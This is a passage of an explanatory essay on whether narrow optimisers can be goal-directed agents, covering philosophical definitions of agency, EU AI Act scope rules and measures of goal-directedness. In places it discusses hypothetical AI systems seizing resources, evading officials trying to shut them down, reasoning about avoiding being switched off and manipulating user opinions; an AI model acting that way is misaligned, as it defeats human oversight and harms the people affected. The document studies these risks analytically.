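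Animals illustrate the second premise most clearly. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger, combined with a belief that there is salad nearby, produces a desire to eat the salad. In other situations the same hunger produces other desires. AlphaZero's desire to arrange the pieces in a winning position can produce a desire to push a particular pawn, but this new desire is narrower than the original. If AlphaZero instead wanted to win chess matches, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play.

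Jebari and Lundborg count a desire as productive if it can lead to others, which protects the fourth premise from apparent counterexamples. Somebody who wants to mend a leaking pipe may come to want money, which is useful in far more situations than a mended pipe, but the desire to mend the pipe was already productive in this sense. The premise then becomes almost true by definition, and the argument depends on identifying the original desire correctly. This is difficult from behaviour alone, because "arrange the pieces in a winning position" and "win chess matches" predict the same moves as long as the system knows only about chess.

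We can tell from AlphaZero's design that it is narrow, because its search covers only legal moves, so it can't consider persuading an opponent to play. For a system with a broad model and open-ended outputs, the design may not be enough to tell us whether it is narrow. Jebari and Lundborg imagine one such system, Iron Ore AI, which has the objective of making pig iron and initially knows very little. Its builders believe it is specialised. As it learns more, it works out that there is ore beneath people's houses and that the residents will object to moving. Jebari and Lundborg think nobody is likely to build such a system by mistake, but they don't argue for this in full.

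The best reply to their argument accepts all four premises and points out that training is an outside influence of the kind mentioned in the third. Jebari and Lundborg say the same of natural selection, which did turn specialised organisms into general agents. They answer that it took billions of years and that artificial evolution is slow unless researchers guide it. But developers do guide training, and they can train a system on a very wide range of tasks. The argument gives us good reason to expect that AlphaZero will not acquire an interest in paper clips by playing more chess, but it is much less useful for predicting what a company will get if it trains a broader successor.

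### Could a narrow system steer the world?

A system that steered the whole world would face many kinds of obstacles. One meant to hold the world price of copper at a certain level, for example, may have to cope with strikes, new mines, tariffs, wars and officials who want to shut it down. It would need to know something about miners to deal with a strike before copper runs short, and something about politics to win over the officials. So it seems that a system able to overcome every kind of obstacle would need every kind of knowledge, and would no longer be narrow. Theorems that link the range of tasks an agent can do to the accuracy of its world model support part of this argument.

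However, a controller can sometimes overcome an obstacle that it doesn't model. A thermostat copes with cold weather, an open window and a broken pane without information about any of them, because all three lower the temperature and heating raises it again. A copper-trading program could offset many small disturbances by watching the price and buying or selling. It would fail against obstacles that didn't affect the price or that trading couldn't fix. If an exchange closed its account, for example, the program would have no response, just as a thermostat has no response to being unplugged.

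Natural selection is a stronger counterexample. Bacteria have evolved resistance to one antibiotic after another, although natural selection has no knowledge of chemistry. It works through an enormous number of attempts, most of which fail. The argument should therefore be amended to require that a system have either broad knowledge or a great many attempts. Trial and error works poorly against opponents who will switch the system off after its first failure.

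Another objection is that a single narrow output might have vast effects. A program that models only molecules could design a drug that saves millions of lives, or a toxin. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a model from EvolutionaryScale that predicts and designs proteins. Users give it part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it fills in the rest. The paper divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier. This judgement is subjective, and the paper cites other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk.

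Even on the more worrying view, the protein model only supplies a design. People choose the target, obtain the materials and respond when something goes wrong. If the authorities found a treatment, the model would not revise its design unless somebody asked it to. An organism that could reproduce might evolve to evade the treatment, but this would happen through natural selection rather than through the model, and selection would favour whatever spread best, whether or not this suited the designer.

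Unlike a molecule, a trading strategy produces money, which is useful for nearly everything. A program that models only prices could in principle earn a fortune. But to use that fortune to overcome a political obstacle, somebody has to know whom to pay and what to ask for. If the program's owners know this, they and the program together may be able to steer a great deal.

A narrow system can therefore change the world enormously, for good or ill. It is much less plausible that it could, by itself, keep the world in a target state when people can resist in ways its model doesn't cover. This makes some routes to disaster less likely, but a system can be dangerous in the wrong hands without being an agent or even being broad.

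### Where EU law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb that is easier to check. A model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

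The rule has exceptions in both directions. The Commission gives examples of models trained for a single task, each using 10²⁴ operations. A model trained only to play chess is outside the rule because it does not generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained only to transcribe speech meets both conditions, since it outputs text, but the Commission still does not count it as general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. A model below the threshold does count if it can do a wide enough range of tasks.

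The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from the end of July, after that month's amendments to the Act, gives the same threshold. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

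This test mostly concerns the range of tasks a model can perform, which corresponds to the limits on objectives and outputs. Neither the definition nor the rule of thumb mentions goals or agency. A company can make a broad model look narrow by adapting it to one job. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) proposes that such a model should still count as general-purpose, because it relies on an internal representation that can serve many tasks the model was never trained for. By contrast, the developers of the transcription model in the Commission's example trained it for transcription from the beginning.

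ESM3 fits the test badly because its many tasks all concern proteins, and the Act does not specify whether generality within one field is enough. Qureshi and colleagues put its training at 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, about ten times the threshold. They attribute this figure to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but that is probably a mistake. The Commission's approximation for language models, given in BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers of general-purpose AI*, is six operations per parameter for each unit of training data. For the smallest version and the 771 billion units that Qureshi and colleagues mention, this comes to about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations, below the threshold. The largest version, with 98 billion parameters, would be well above it.

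Even the largest version does not generate human language, so it fails the other condition. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. The Act has stricter duties for models that pose "systemic risk", and its criteria for identifying such models mention biological sequences, but those duties apply only to models that count as general-purpose.

The Act covers some narrow systems under a separate "high-risk" category, which depends on what people use a system for. The rules for uses such as recruitment and policing will apply from December 2027. A system can fall outside the category if it only does preparatory work for a human decision. But according to Mayer Brown, the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 does not treat a specific recommendation as preparatory. A program that only ranks job applicants can therefore be high-risk, even if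 a person makes the final choice.

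## Goal-directedness, agency and personhood: how they are defined

Even when we know how narrow a system is, whether it has goals or is an agent depends on how those terms are defined. The loosest definitions cover almost every controller, while the strictest cover hardly any machine. Facal (2026) notes in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that AI researchers often call something an agent without supposing that it has subjective experience or moral responsibility, and that this is in tension with how philosophers use the word.

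Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, take a strict view of agency. They deny that the AI systems of the time were genuine agents, partly because these systems worked within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. By this standard, neither a route finder nor a program that books flights and chases refunds is a genuine agent, so we need weaker definitions to tell them apart.

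### Describing a system as if it had a goal

The weakest definition in common use comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking the intentional stance towards something means attributing beliefs and goals to it and predicting that it will act sensibly given them. A person playing against Stockfish cannot follow its calculations but can predict that it will capture an undefended queen. For Dennett, the usefulness of such predictions justifies talk of goals, whether or not we find a stored goal inside the machine.

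In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung uses this idea to define minimal goal-directedness. A system has it if it aims for certain states in many situations and maintains them when something disturbs them. "Aims for" here means only that the description helps us predict, understand or control the system. A bacterium that avoids noxious substances and a chess engine both qualify. A pocket calculator does not, because saying that it wants to get its sums right adds nothing to what we can predict from arithmetic, and there is no state that it seeks out or maintains.

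The route finder falls between the chess engine and the calculator. Although we can't predict the order in which it will list 81,998 bars, we can predict that no other order will give a shorter route. This kind of prediction makes it useful to talk about goals. But once the route finder has printed the list, it does nothing to keep anyone on the route.

If we look only at what a system actually does, we may also mistake an accident for a goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. We could describe the rock as minimising the flow of water, since no other rock would reduce the flow more, but the rock would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider.

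### Adapting to changed effects

Kenton and colleagues propose a stricter test, which defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. By this test, a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

The worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, standing on ice. The mouse chooses left or right. With probability 0.75 it ends up in the square it chose, and otherwise it slips into the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

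0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, the chance is 0.30, so it does better to choose right. Now suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse reaches the square it chose only a quarter of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has had enough trials to learn about the new ice will choose left. A mechanical toy that always heads right would still go right.

Two more experiments show why the mouse adapts. In one, the experimenter makes the chance of getting cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered to it only as a means to the cheese. In the other, the experimenter stops the mouse's choice from affecting where it ends up. The mouse then stops adapting to the location of the cheese as well, so it must have been adapting for the sake of its choice's consequences.

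Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into an algorithm. They prove that it correctly identifies a system's decisions and the outcomes those decisions are meant to achieve, under assumptions that include agents choosing optimally and finding out about each change. The algorithm can make mistakes when the assumptions fail. In a model of a robot that helps a person and has exactly the same objective, it treats the two as a single agent.

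If a bridge closes and somebody updates the table of travel times, the route finder prints a different route, but it is applying the same rule to a new input, as a thermostat does on a colder day. To apply the causal definition, we have to change the effects of the printed list. Suppose the van's driver always misreads the list and visits the first two stops in the wrong order. The best list to print would then have those two stops already swapped, but the route finder prints the same list as before. Its calculation contains nothing about what drivers do with lists, and it can allow for this driver only if somebody rewrites the problem. So it is not an agent with respect to the drive.

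The answer is different if we leave the driver out and consider only the printed order and the length that the program computes for it. The table then determines how the order affects the length. If we change the table, the program picks a different order because the orders now have different computed lengths. With only these variables, the route finder passes the test. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables we include. This is less of a problem than it sounds, but it means that when we ask whether a system is an agent, we also have to name the outcome it might be pursuing. The route finder selects orders for their computed length, not for when the driver gets home.

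A program that only gives advice can still pass the test for an outcome outside the computer. One proposal for making recommender systems safer is to score them on the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than on actual clicks, so that changing people's opinions does not raise their score. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually fit such a model to past behaviour. If people began to respond differently to what they saw, the predictions would change, and the next round of training would produce different recommendations. The system would therefore be adapting to how it influences people. A route planner that learns travel times from traffic partly caused by its own advice may raise the same problem.

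### Trained networks and the process that made them

If somebody replaces a room's heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the device on when the room is cold, making the room colder. By the causal definition, the thermostat is therefore not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process of designing it does count as an agent.

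Kenton and colleagues treat trained networks in the same way. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its policy based on the resulting rewards. If the actions had different effects, training would produce a different policy, so the training process is an agent. Developers usually freeze the network's parameters after training. The resulting policy is generally not an agent, because it would respond to each observation in the same way even if its actions had different effects. For example, if somebody rewired the controls of a video game, a frozen network would keep pressing the same buttons.

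Kenton and colleagues consider it an insight to count the training process as the agent, rather than the network it produces, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. However, this is inconvenient for anyone concerned with safety. A frozen network may skilfully pursue an outcome past every kind of obstacle that came up in training, and the people in its way have to deal with the network even if the agent was the training process.

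It is also unclear what counts as a frozen policy when a system can take in new information. A person who is told that a lever now does the opposite of what it used to do will adapt at once, and a language model with fixed parameters may respond just as sensibly to the same sentence. The model's behaviour is the same however we describe it, but it passes the test if we count this as a change of policy and fails if we say it is applying one enormous policy to a new input.

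### From having a goal to being an agent

The causal definition does not require foresight. Kenton and colleagues contrast it with Richard Ngo's criteria, which describe systems that are agents in a much stronger sense. There are six, each of which can be present to a greater or lesser degree:

- self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour has effects there;
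- planning: it considers many possible sequences of actions, some of them long;
- consequentialism: it chooses between them by the value of their outcomes;
- scale: effects that are far away or far in the future make a difference to its choice;
- coherence: all its parts work towards the plan it has judged best;
- flexibility: it revises its plans when circumstances change.

The chess engine plans, judges moves by the positions they lead to, and starts a new search after every reply. It has no self-awareness, and nothing beyond the current game affects its choice. The plan finder considers actions in the real world, with effects that might last for years. But it works from fixed data, so it is less flexible than the chess engine. It also lacks self-awareness. Its model can include the company's customers and suppliers but leave out the computer that prints the plans.

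Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, use a shorter list of three pillars of agency, which are also matters of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system, and so its capacity to bring about outcomes. Goal-directedness is its tendency to prefer some outcomes to others. Intelligence is its ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Bengio and colleagues claim that people could lose control of a system only if it had all three, so removing any one would prevent most dangers of this kind. Their proposed "Scientist AI" is meant to answer questions without pursuing goals, and its affordances would also be restricted. Narrowness weakens intelligence instead, and they think a narrow agent might be safe to operate if its abilities were limited enough.

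To explain goal-directedness, Bengio and colleagues compare a chess program with a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories. The chess program prefers winning to losing, but it could just as well have had the opposite preference. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, because the data determine which probabilities are right. It would acquire a preference if its developers gave one category twice the weight of the others.

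This comparison is hard to extend to the route finder. The table of travel times determines which tour is shortest, so printing that tour seems no more goal-directed than reporting an accurate probability. But the table also determines which tour is longest, and somebody decided that the program should look for the shortest. A chess position likewise determines which moves win and which lose. So both programs work on a question that has a right answer, given an objective that somebody could have reversed. The clearest difference between them is in their affordances, since the chess program's moves change the game in which it has a preference, while the route finder's output changes nothing in the table. For simple optimisers, at least, the first two pillars are less separate than the list of pillars suggests.

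It is also doubtful that an agent must meet all three criteria. Bengio and colleagues say that people with locked-in syndrome, who are fully intelligent but almost completely unable to move, have zero affordances. Taken strictly, their criteria would imply that these people are not agents. Dung more plausibly treats them as agents who cannot affect the world directly. The difference matters for narrow systems because limiting a system's outputs might leave an agent intact inside it.

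*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is more specific about how a goal leads to action. It defines agentic planning as using a model of the world to work out how to achieve an objective, and then carrying out the plan. The standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. Unlike the internal-search definition of Hubinger and colleagues, this definition doesn't require a machine to have an explicit formula for its objective. The machine only has to do something close enough to human planning for us to predict its behaviour on that basis.

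AlphaGo and AlphaZero meet this standard, as does MuZero, a related program that learns its own model of a game. Thermostats and bottle caps do not. Carlsmith emphasises planning partly because people readily say a thermostat is "trying" to keep a house warm, but are much less tempted to say it plans to. Carlsmith is unsure about AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, because it carries out long and complicated strategies but may not do anything much like representing their consequences.

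Carlsmith does not count systems that merely generate plans as agentic planners. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request qualifies only if it chose what to write in order to promote some objective of its own. Carlsmith allows that a system that can only answer questions may be an agentic planner, depending on how it chooses its answers.

The plan finder ranks plans by the profit they would bring if the company followed them. Karnofsky's two instructions for a tool describe this program. A slightly different program might rank the texts it could print by the profit that printing each one would bring. This second program would leave out a lucrative step if it predicted that the step would put readers off, and it might exaggerate the likely returns if that made readers more willing to act. Both programs could have the same data, computing power and printer, but only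 the second would choose its output for the effects of printing it.

Agentic planning alone is not enough to create the dangers that concern Carlsmith. A planner also needs strategic awareness, which means that its models represent reasonably well what would happen if it gained or kept power over people and the real world. AlphaGo has none, because its model covers only the game of Go. A chess engine may therefore be an agent in Carlsmith's sense without being able to discover a reason to avoid being switched off.

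### How little agency requires

Philosophers have also asked what the simplest agents are like. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) starts from Fred Dretske's criteria, on which an agent learns to produce outputs selectively in response to its inputs. Nearly every machine-learning system does this, so Butlin adds a distinction between supervised and reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, a system learns to give better outputs for individual inputs, such as labels for photographs. In reinforcement learning, an output can be valuable because of the inputs it leads to later, and the system learns to exploit this over a series of interactions. Butlin concludes that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that those trained by supervised learning are not.

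Two chess networks, one trained to copy the moves of grandmasters and the other trained by playing against itself, might choose the same move in every position of a particular game. On Butlin's account, only the second would be an agent, because only its training was sensitive to the consequences of moves. Kenton and colleagues agree that training matters, but they would generally deny that either network was an agent once its weights were frozen.

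Dung avoids a single dividing line by scoring systems on five dimensions. Goal-directedness is one. At its minimal level, it is the kind shared by bacteria and chess engines. At a higher level, a system represents the value of different outcomes and how its actions lead to them, and works out which action has the highest expected value. The table-based learner that Skalse described stays at the lower level, because it stores only how well each action has worked. The other dimensions are:

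- autonomy, the ability to start acting without a prompt and, at higher levels, to learn from the world instead of relying on built-in knowledge;
- efficacy, the ability to affect the world without someone else's help;
- planning, which must rest on a learned sensitivity to what is useful for later goals;
- intentionality, the ability to act for reasons and to reflect on them.

The route finder and the plan finder lack even minimal efficacy because a person has to act on their output. More strangely, Dung's condition on planning excludes hard-wired planning, however many steps ahead it goes, though a program trained by reinforcement learning meets it. Stockfish is hard to classify because people wrote its search procedure but its evaluation of positions comes from a trained network.

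Chai and Railton's University of Michigan working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026) lists seven capacities instead: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. These work together, so that a system that has formed an expectation, for example, can compare it with what happens and learn from the difference. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it can swim towards light, dodge immediate threats and find a place to anchor on a reef, and Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that it is a modest sort of agent. They say the same of a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room and starts up when it detects dust, whereas a motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any agency.

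Google DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaFold are both powerful, narrow systems. AlphaGo is a "specialist agent" because it learned policies for choosing moves over the course of a game, but people don't usually call AlphaFold an agent, because it predicts protein structures and takes no further action. This distinction rests on ordinary usage rather than proof, but it shows that people who use the word "agent" carefully don't apply it to every powerful system.

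*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) goes further and picks out one essential property of an agent, the ability to model what would happen if it took various actions. The sponge larva presumably can't do this. A chess engine can, within a game, since its search works out what would follow from each move it might make. The route finder compares tours that a van might make, which are not its own actions.

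In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle reject attempts to measure how much agency a system has. They argue that people attribute agency to one another, and to machines, in particular social settings. In one study they cite, some people who talked to a chatbot came to see it as an agent and others did not. They also warn, rightly, that companies may benefit from describing their products as agents, because this shifts blame for harm away from the developers. Whether something is an agent in the sense that we can hold it to account may well depend on social practice. But whether a route finder would change its list for a careless driver does not depend on what anybody thinks of it, and we can test this directly.

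### Conditions of personhood

Persons are agents with several further abilities. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) draws on Dennett's conditions for personhood. A person must be an intentional system, meaning something we can usefully describe as having beliefs and goals. It must also be able to treat others as intentional systems and communicate in language, and it must be self-aware enough to reflect on itself and so "induce oneself to change".

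Dennett holds that communication depends on understanding other minds, and Paul Grice's theory of meaning explains why. When Anna asks Ben for the salt, she intends him to recognise that she intends him to pass it. A machine that prints "pass the salt" at regular intervals may also get the salt passed, but without intending anything.

Another philosopher, Harry Frankfurt, thinks that what is essential to being a person is having desires about one's own desires. Many animals want things, but a smoker who wishes to be rid of a craving for cigarettes also has an attitude towards one of those wants. As Ward reads Frankfurt, a creature without any such attitudes would not be a person, however clever it was at getting what it wanted.

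Ward combines these ideas into three necessary conditions for an AI system to be a person, and leaves open whether they are sufficient. The first is agency. Ward says a system is an agent if it is useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals, and also if it adapts robustly, in a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. These two descriptions are meant to be equivalent, but they seem not to be, because it is very useful to describe a chess engine like Stockfish as having a goal, even though it can pursue that goal in only one environment. Ward does mention that narrow systems may adapt only in limited environments such as chess, and the two descriptions may agree more closely when the range of situations is wide.

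The second condition is theory of mind, which is the ability to have beliefs about others' beliefs, along with the ability to use it in language. The third is self-awareness, which Ward divides into four parts:

- Knowledge about oneself can be ordinary factual knowledge. A language model may have learned from its training data how models like it work.
- Self-location is knowing that a fact applies to oneself. A shopper who follows a trail of spilled sugar may know that someone is making a mess before realising that the torn bag is in his own trolley. Similarly, a program might know that certain systems should send regular reports, but send none because it doesn't know that it is one of them.
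- Introspection is learning about oneself from internal information. In one experiment that Ward cites, researchers trained language models to make risky decisions. The models could then describe this tendency, although no training example had mentioned it.
- Self-reflection is evaluating one's own aims and being able to change them as a result.

In January 2025, Ward judged the evidence about language models mixed and knew of no tests for self-reflection. Ward also notes that people who write about AI risk usually assume an agent's goals are fixed. A system capable of self-reflection might revise its goals, so person-like traits could make it harder to predict.

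### Why a chess engine needs no model of itself

Several of these traits require a system to represent itself. All four parts of self-awareness do by definition. Second-order desires do because they are about the system's own desires, and Grice's kind of communication does because a speaker intends others to understand the speaker's own intention in a certain way. Dung's highest dimension, intentionality, also seems to require self-representation if acting for reasons means reflecting on one's reasons.

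A plan finder can model other people without modelling itself. To choose between two messages to a supplier, for example, it may have to predict that the supplier wrongly believes that a rival has made a lower offer. A good model of the supplier needs to represent that belief, but it doesn't need to represent the plan finder.

A chess engine can do without self-representation because the outcome of a move depends only on the position and the moves that follow, not on what kind of machine chose the move, who owns it or what will happen to it after the game. The engine does need information about which side is to move, but this is part of the description of the position, and the search handles both sides in the same way. In a timed game, the engine also has to ration its search time, but a simple rule based on the clock is enough.

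An imperfect engine could still benefit from information about itself. A human player who is bad at endgames may avoid exchanging pieces, and an engine with information about its own weaknesses could do the same. But perfect play would never require this information. In the stored endgame tables, for example, the winning moves are the same for every player.

Self-representation matters more when a system's own condition affects the outcome it is pursuing. A household robot that had no measure of its arm's length would break things, and one that did not monitor its battery would stop halfway through the washing-up. Such a robot needs a model of its own body but not the ability to question its aims, so many systems that act in the physical world could succeed without being anything like persons.

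### Consciousness is a separate question

None of the definitions of optimisation mentions conscious experience, and neither do most of the definitions of agency. Dung deliberately describes intentional agency without presupposing consciousness, but admits that this is controversial. One could hold that only things with experiences can act for reasons, in which case no list of abilities would be enough to establish that a machine is an intentional agent.

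Chai and Railton distinguish two senses of "consciousness". Access consciousness is the ability to represent one's own mental states and use this to guide thought and action. Phenomenal consciousness is having experiences, such as sights and pains. A system that builds a model of itself may have the beginnings of access consciousness. They see little reason at present to think that existing AI agents have phenomenal consciousness, but stress how little anyone understands it. They also leave open whether artificial agents would need consciousness or emotion to match humans at solving problems of every kind.

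A proof that a walking tour is the shortest consists of steps that anyone can check, and it would be just as valid if the narrow optimiser that computed it had been conscious. Finding that a program was conscious would matter a great deal to how we ought to treat it, but we could not infer from that what the program was optimising.

### The five systems compared

| System | Minimal goal-directedness (Dung) | Adapts if its outputs have different effects (Kenton and colleagues) | Weak or missing pillars (Bengio and colleagues) | Agentic planning (Carlsmith) | Person-like traits |
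|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Disputed | No, except together with its designers | Intelligence | No | None |
| Route finder | Disputed | Not for the drive; yes for the computed length | Affordances; perhaps goal-directedness | No | None |
| Chess engine | Yes | No, except together with its developers | Affordances; breadth of intelligence | Yes | None |
| Natural selection | Disputed | Probably | Intelligence | No | None |
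| Plan finder | Disputed | No | Affordances; perhaps goal-directedness | No | Perhaps a model of other people's beliefs |

Some of these entries apply a definition to a case not discussed in its source. Even so, the route finder shows that an optimiser in the mathematical sense need not meet any of these criteria with respect to the outside world. It found a global optimum among more tours than anyone could list, and its output did not depend on whether anyone ever followed the tour. A system that steers the world past obstacles has a better claim to minimal goal-directedness, because the term mostly means keeping to a target despite disturbance.

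The thermostat is a disputed case because it fits Dung's definition by keeping a room at 20 degrees in many kinds of weather, yet all its behaviour follows from one rule about a switch. Someone who knows that rule learns almost nothing more from being told that the thermostat wants the room to be warm. Jebari and Lundborg still call it an agent.

Stockfish meets Carlsmith's definition because, like AlphaZero, it searches through the consequences of its moves. It fails the causal test because its programmers built the rules of chess into it. If a tournament changed how knights move, Stockfish would keep analysing the old game until someone rewrote its code. The two verdicts are compatible because Carlsmith's definition concerns how the engine chooses a move, while the causal test concerns whether it would learn that the effects of its moves had changed.

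Natural selection shows the opposite pattern. When soot darkened the trees of industrial England, birds could see pale moths more easily, and dark moths spread. The moths' colours changed because the effects of colour on survival had changed, just as a policy changes in training. If colour had stopped affecting survival and reproduction, selection would have stopped acting on it. Natural selection therefore seems to pass the causal test, although it has no model of moths or birds and does not plan. It is less clear whether it has a goal. Predicting that a population will become better adapted is useful, but selection does not maintain any particular state, and a trait that spreads in one century may die out in the next.

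The plan finder's entries could change without changing the program. As described, it runs once on fixed data, and it would print the same plan even if the company's staff routinely failed at the third step. Suppose the company instead reran it every week on data that included the results of its earlier advice. The failed steps would show up as lower profits, the predictions would adjust, and later plans would avoid steps the staff couldn't carry out. The program, the data collection and the weekly rerun would together adapt to the effects of the program's advice, so by the causal definition they would together be an agent.

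## How goal-directedness is tested

Several of the five systems in the last section remained disputed because the definitions don't specify how much evidence of a goal is enough. Researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness rather than rely on judgement, but they have not agreed on a standard test. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that work on evaluating agents is split among groups who do not share a definition of "agent". Many of the tests start from Dennett's idea that a system has a goal to the extent that attributing one helps us predict what it does.

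### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set two kinds of explanation against each other. A device explanation is a rule that maps what a system observes directly to what it does. An agent explanation names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best available step towards it. An observer works out how probable each kind of explanation makes the observed behaviour. If the two start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

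P(agent) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

A falling stone is a device, because its curved path is predicted by Newton's laws and not by a wish to reach the ground. A thermostat is borderline, since "heat when the room is below the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. One of AlphaGo's networks can play Go at a high level by reacting to each position, without the program's usual search through later moves. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The test can therefore classify a purely reactive system as an agent, although researchers have since found signs of planning inside some game-playing networks.

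The experiments compared two kinds of explanation for the path of a triangle, which the researchers steered around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Device explanations were rules that chose each step from the contents of the square in front and the direction of the last step. Agent explanations gave the triangle the goal of reaching one of the balloons, with some allowance for mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path had a probability of about 1 in 82,000 under the agent explanations and 1 in 77 million under the device explanations, so the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The triangle also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although it needed only 36. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 100 million to 1 in favour of a device.

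These results depend on which explanations the researchers compared. The test classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device. We might say that it wanted to avoid bumping into them, but that goal was not one of the four considered. Neither kind of explanation predicted the path of a randomly moving triangle well, but the device rules did slightly better, so the test classified it as a device with probability 0.92.

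### How much better than chance a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use a matter of degree instead of two categories. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular objective than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a policy π and an objective *U*, it is

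MEG(π, *U*) = max E[ Σ ( log *p*(*d*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

The sum is over the system's decisions. At each decision, the system chooses *d* from *n* options, and *p*(*d*) is the probability that a model of something pursuing *U* assigns to *d*. E is the average over the situations and choices that the policy produces.

The maximum is over a family of models, because a clumsy chess player may be trying just as hard to win as a strong one. For each achievable average score on the objective, the family contains the most random policy that achieves it. For a single decision, this policy chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(β*u*), where *u* is the option's expected score. Every option is equally likely when β is zero, and the policy makes fewer mistakes as β grows.

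MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best model in the family also gives the cheese a probability of 0.8. On average, the logarithm (to base 2) of the probability it gives to the mouse's choice is

0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = −0.72

Random guessing would give −1, so the mouse scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that chooses at random scores zero. (The paper uses natural logarithms, which turn these scores into 0.19, 0.69 and zero.)

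Suppose a chess player has 30 legal moves, one of which is best and the rest equally bad. A player who chooses at random scores zero. One who always finds the best move gets the maximum score of log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. One who finds it 80% of the time, and otherwise picks at random from the other 29, scores about 3.2 bits. The scores for separate decisions add up, so 40 perfect moves of this kind would score about 196 bits. Long tasks therefore allow higher scores than short ones, so we should compare systems only on the same task.

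Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power also gives 4.9 bits for finding the best of 30 moves. But a player who always chooses the worst move scores zero on his measure and 4.9 bits on MEG, because losing so reliably is not due to chance. MacDermott and colleagues mention that anyone who dislikes this can make the scores for worse-than-random play negative.

Easier goals give lower scores. If six of the 30 moves preserve a win, and only the result counts, a player who always chooses one of the six scores log₂(30/6), or 2.3 bits. MacDermott and colleagues calculated the best policy for reaching a goal area while avoiding a cliff in a simulated world of 4 by 10 squares. The best policy scored 37.8 in natural units when the goal area was one square, but 18.9 when it was four squares, because doing well was less remarkable.

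MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero on the measure for an outcome its decisions cannot affect. Any system without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly the outputs it produces, so the score is informative only if we choose an outcome beyond the outputs themselves.

The route finder shows another limit of MEG. If the table of travel times is accurate and the driver follows the list, the route finder scores as highly for the length of the actual drive as for the length it computed. The causal definition of an agent distinguishes these two objectives, but MEG covers only situations in which we observe the system, and with a careful driver the two lengths are always equal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest also measuring behaviour after deliberate changes to the environment. If the driver were made to misread the list, for example, the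 route finder's score for the actual drive would usually fall.

### Unable or unwilling?

A system may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these with the ratio

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

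A score of 1 means that the system makes full use of its abilities, and a score of 0 means that it does no better than random choice. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices give a tower with an average height of 15 cm, and the model builds one of 16 cm. If it could have reached 17 cm by measuring the blocks as well as it can, it scores (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.5.

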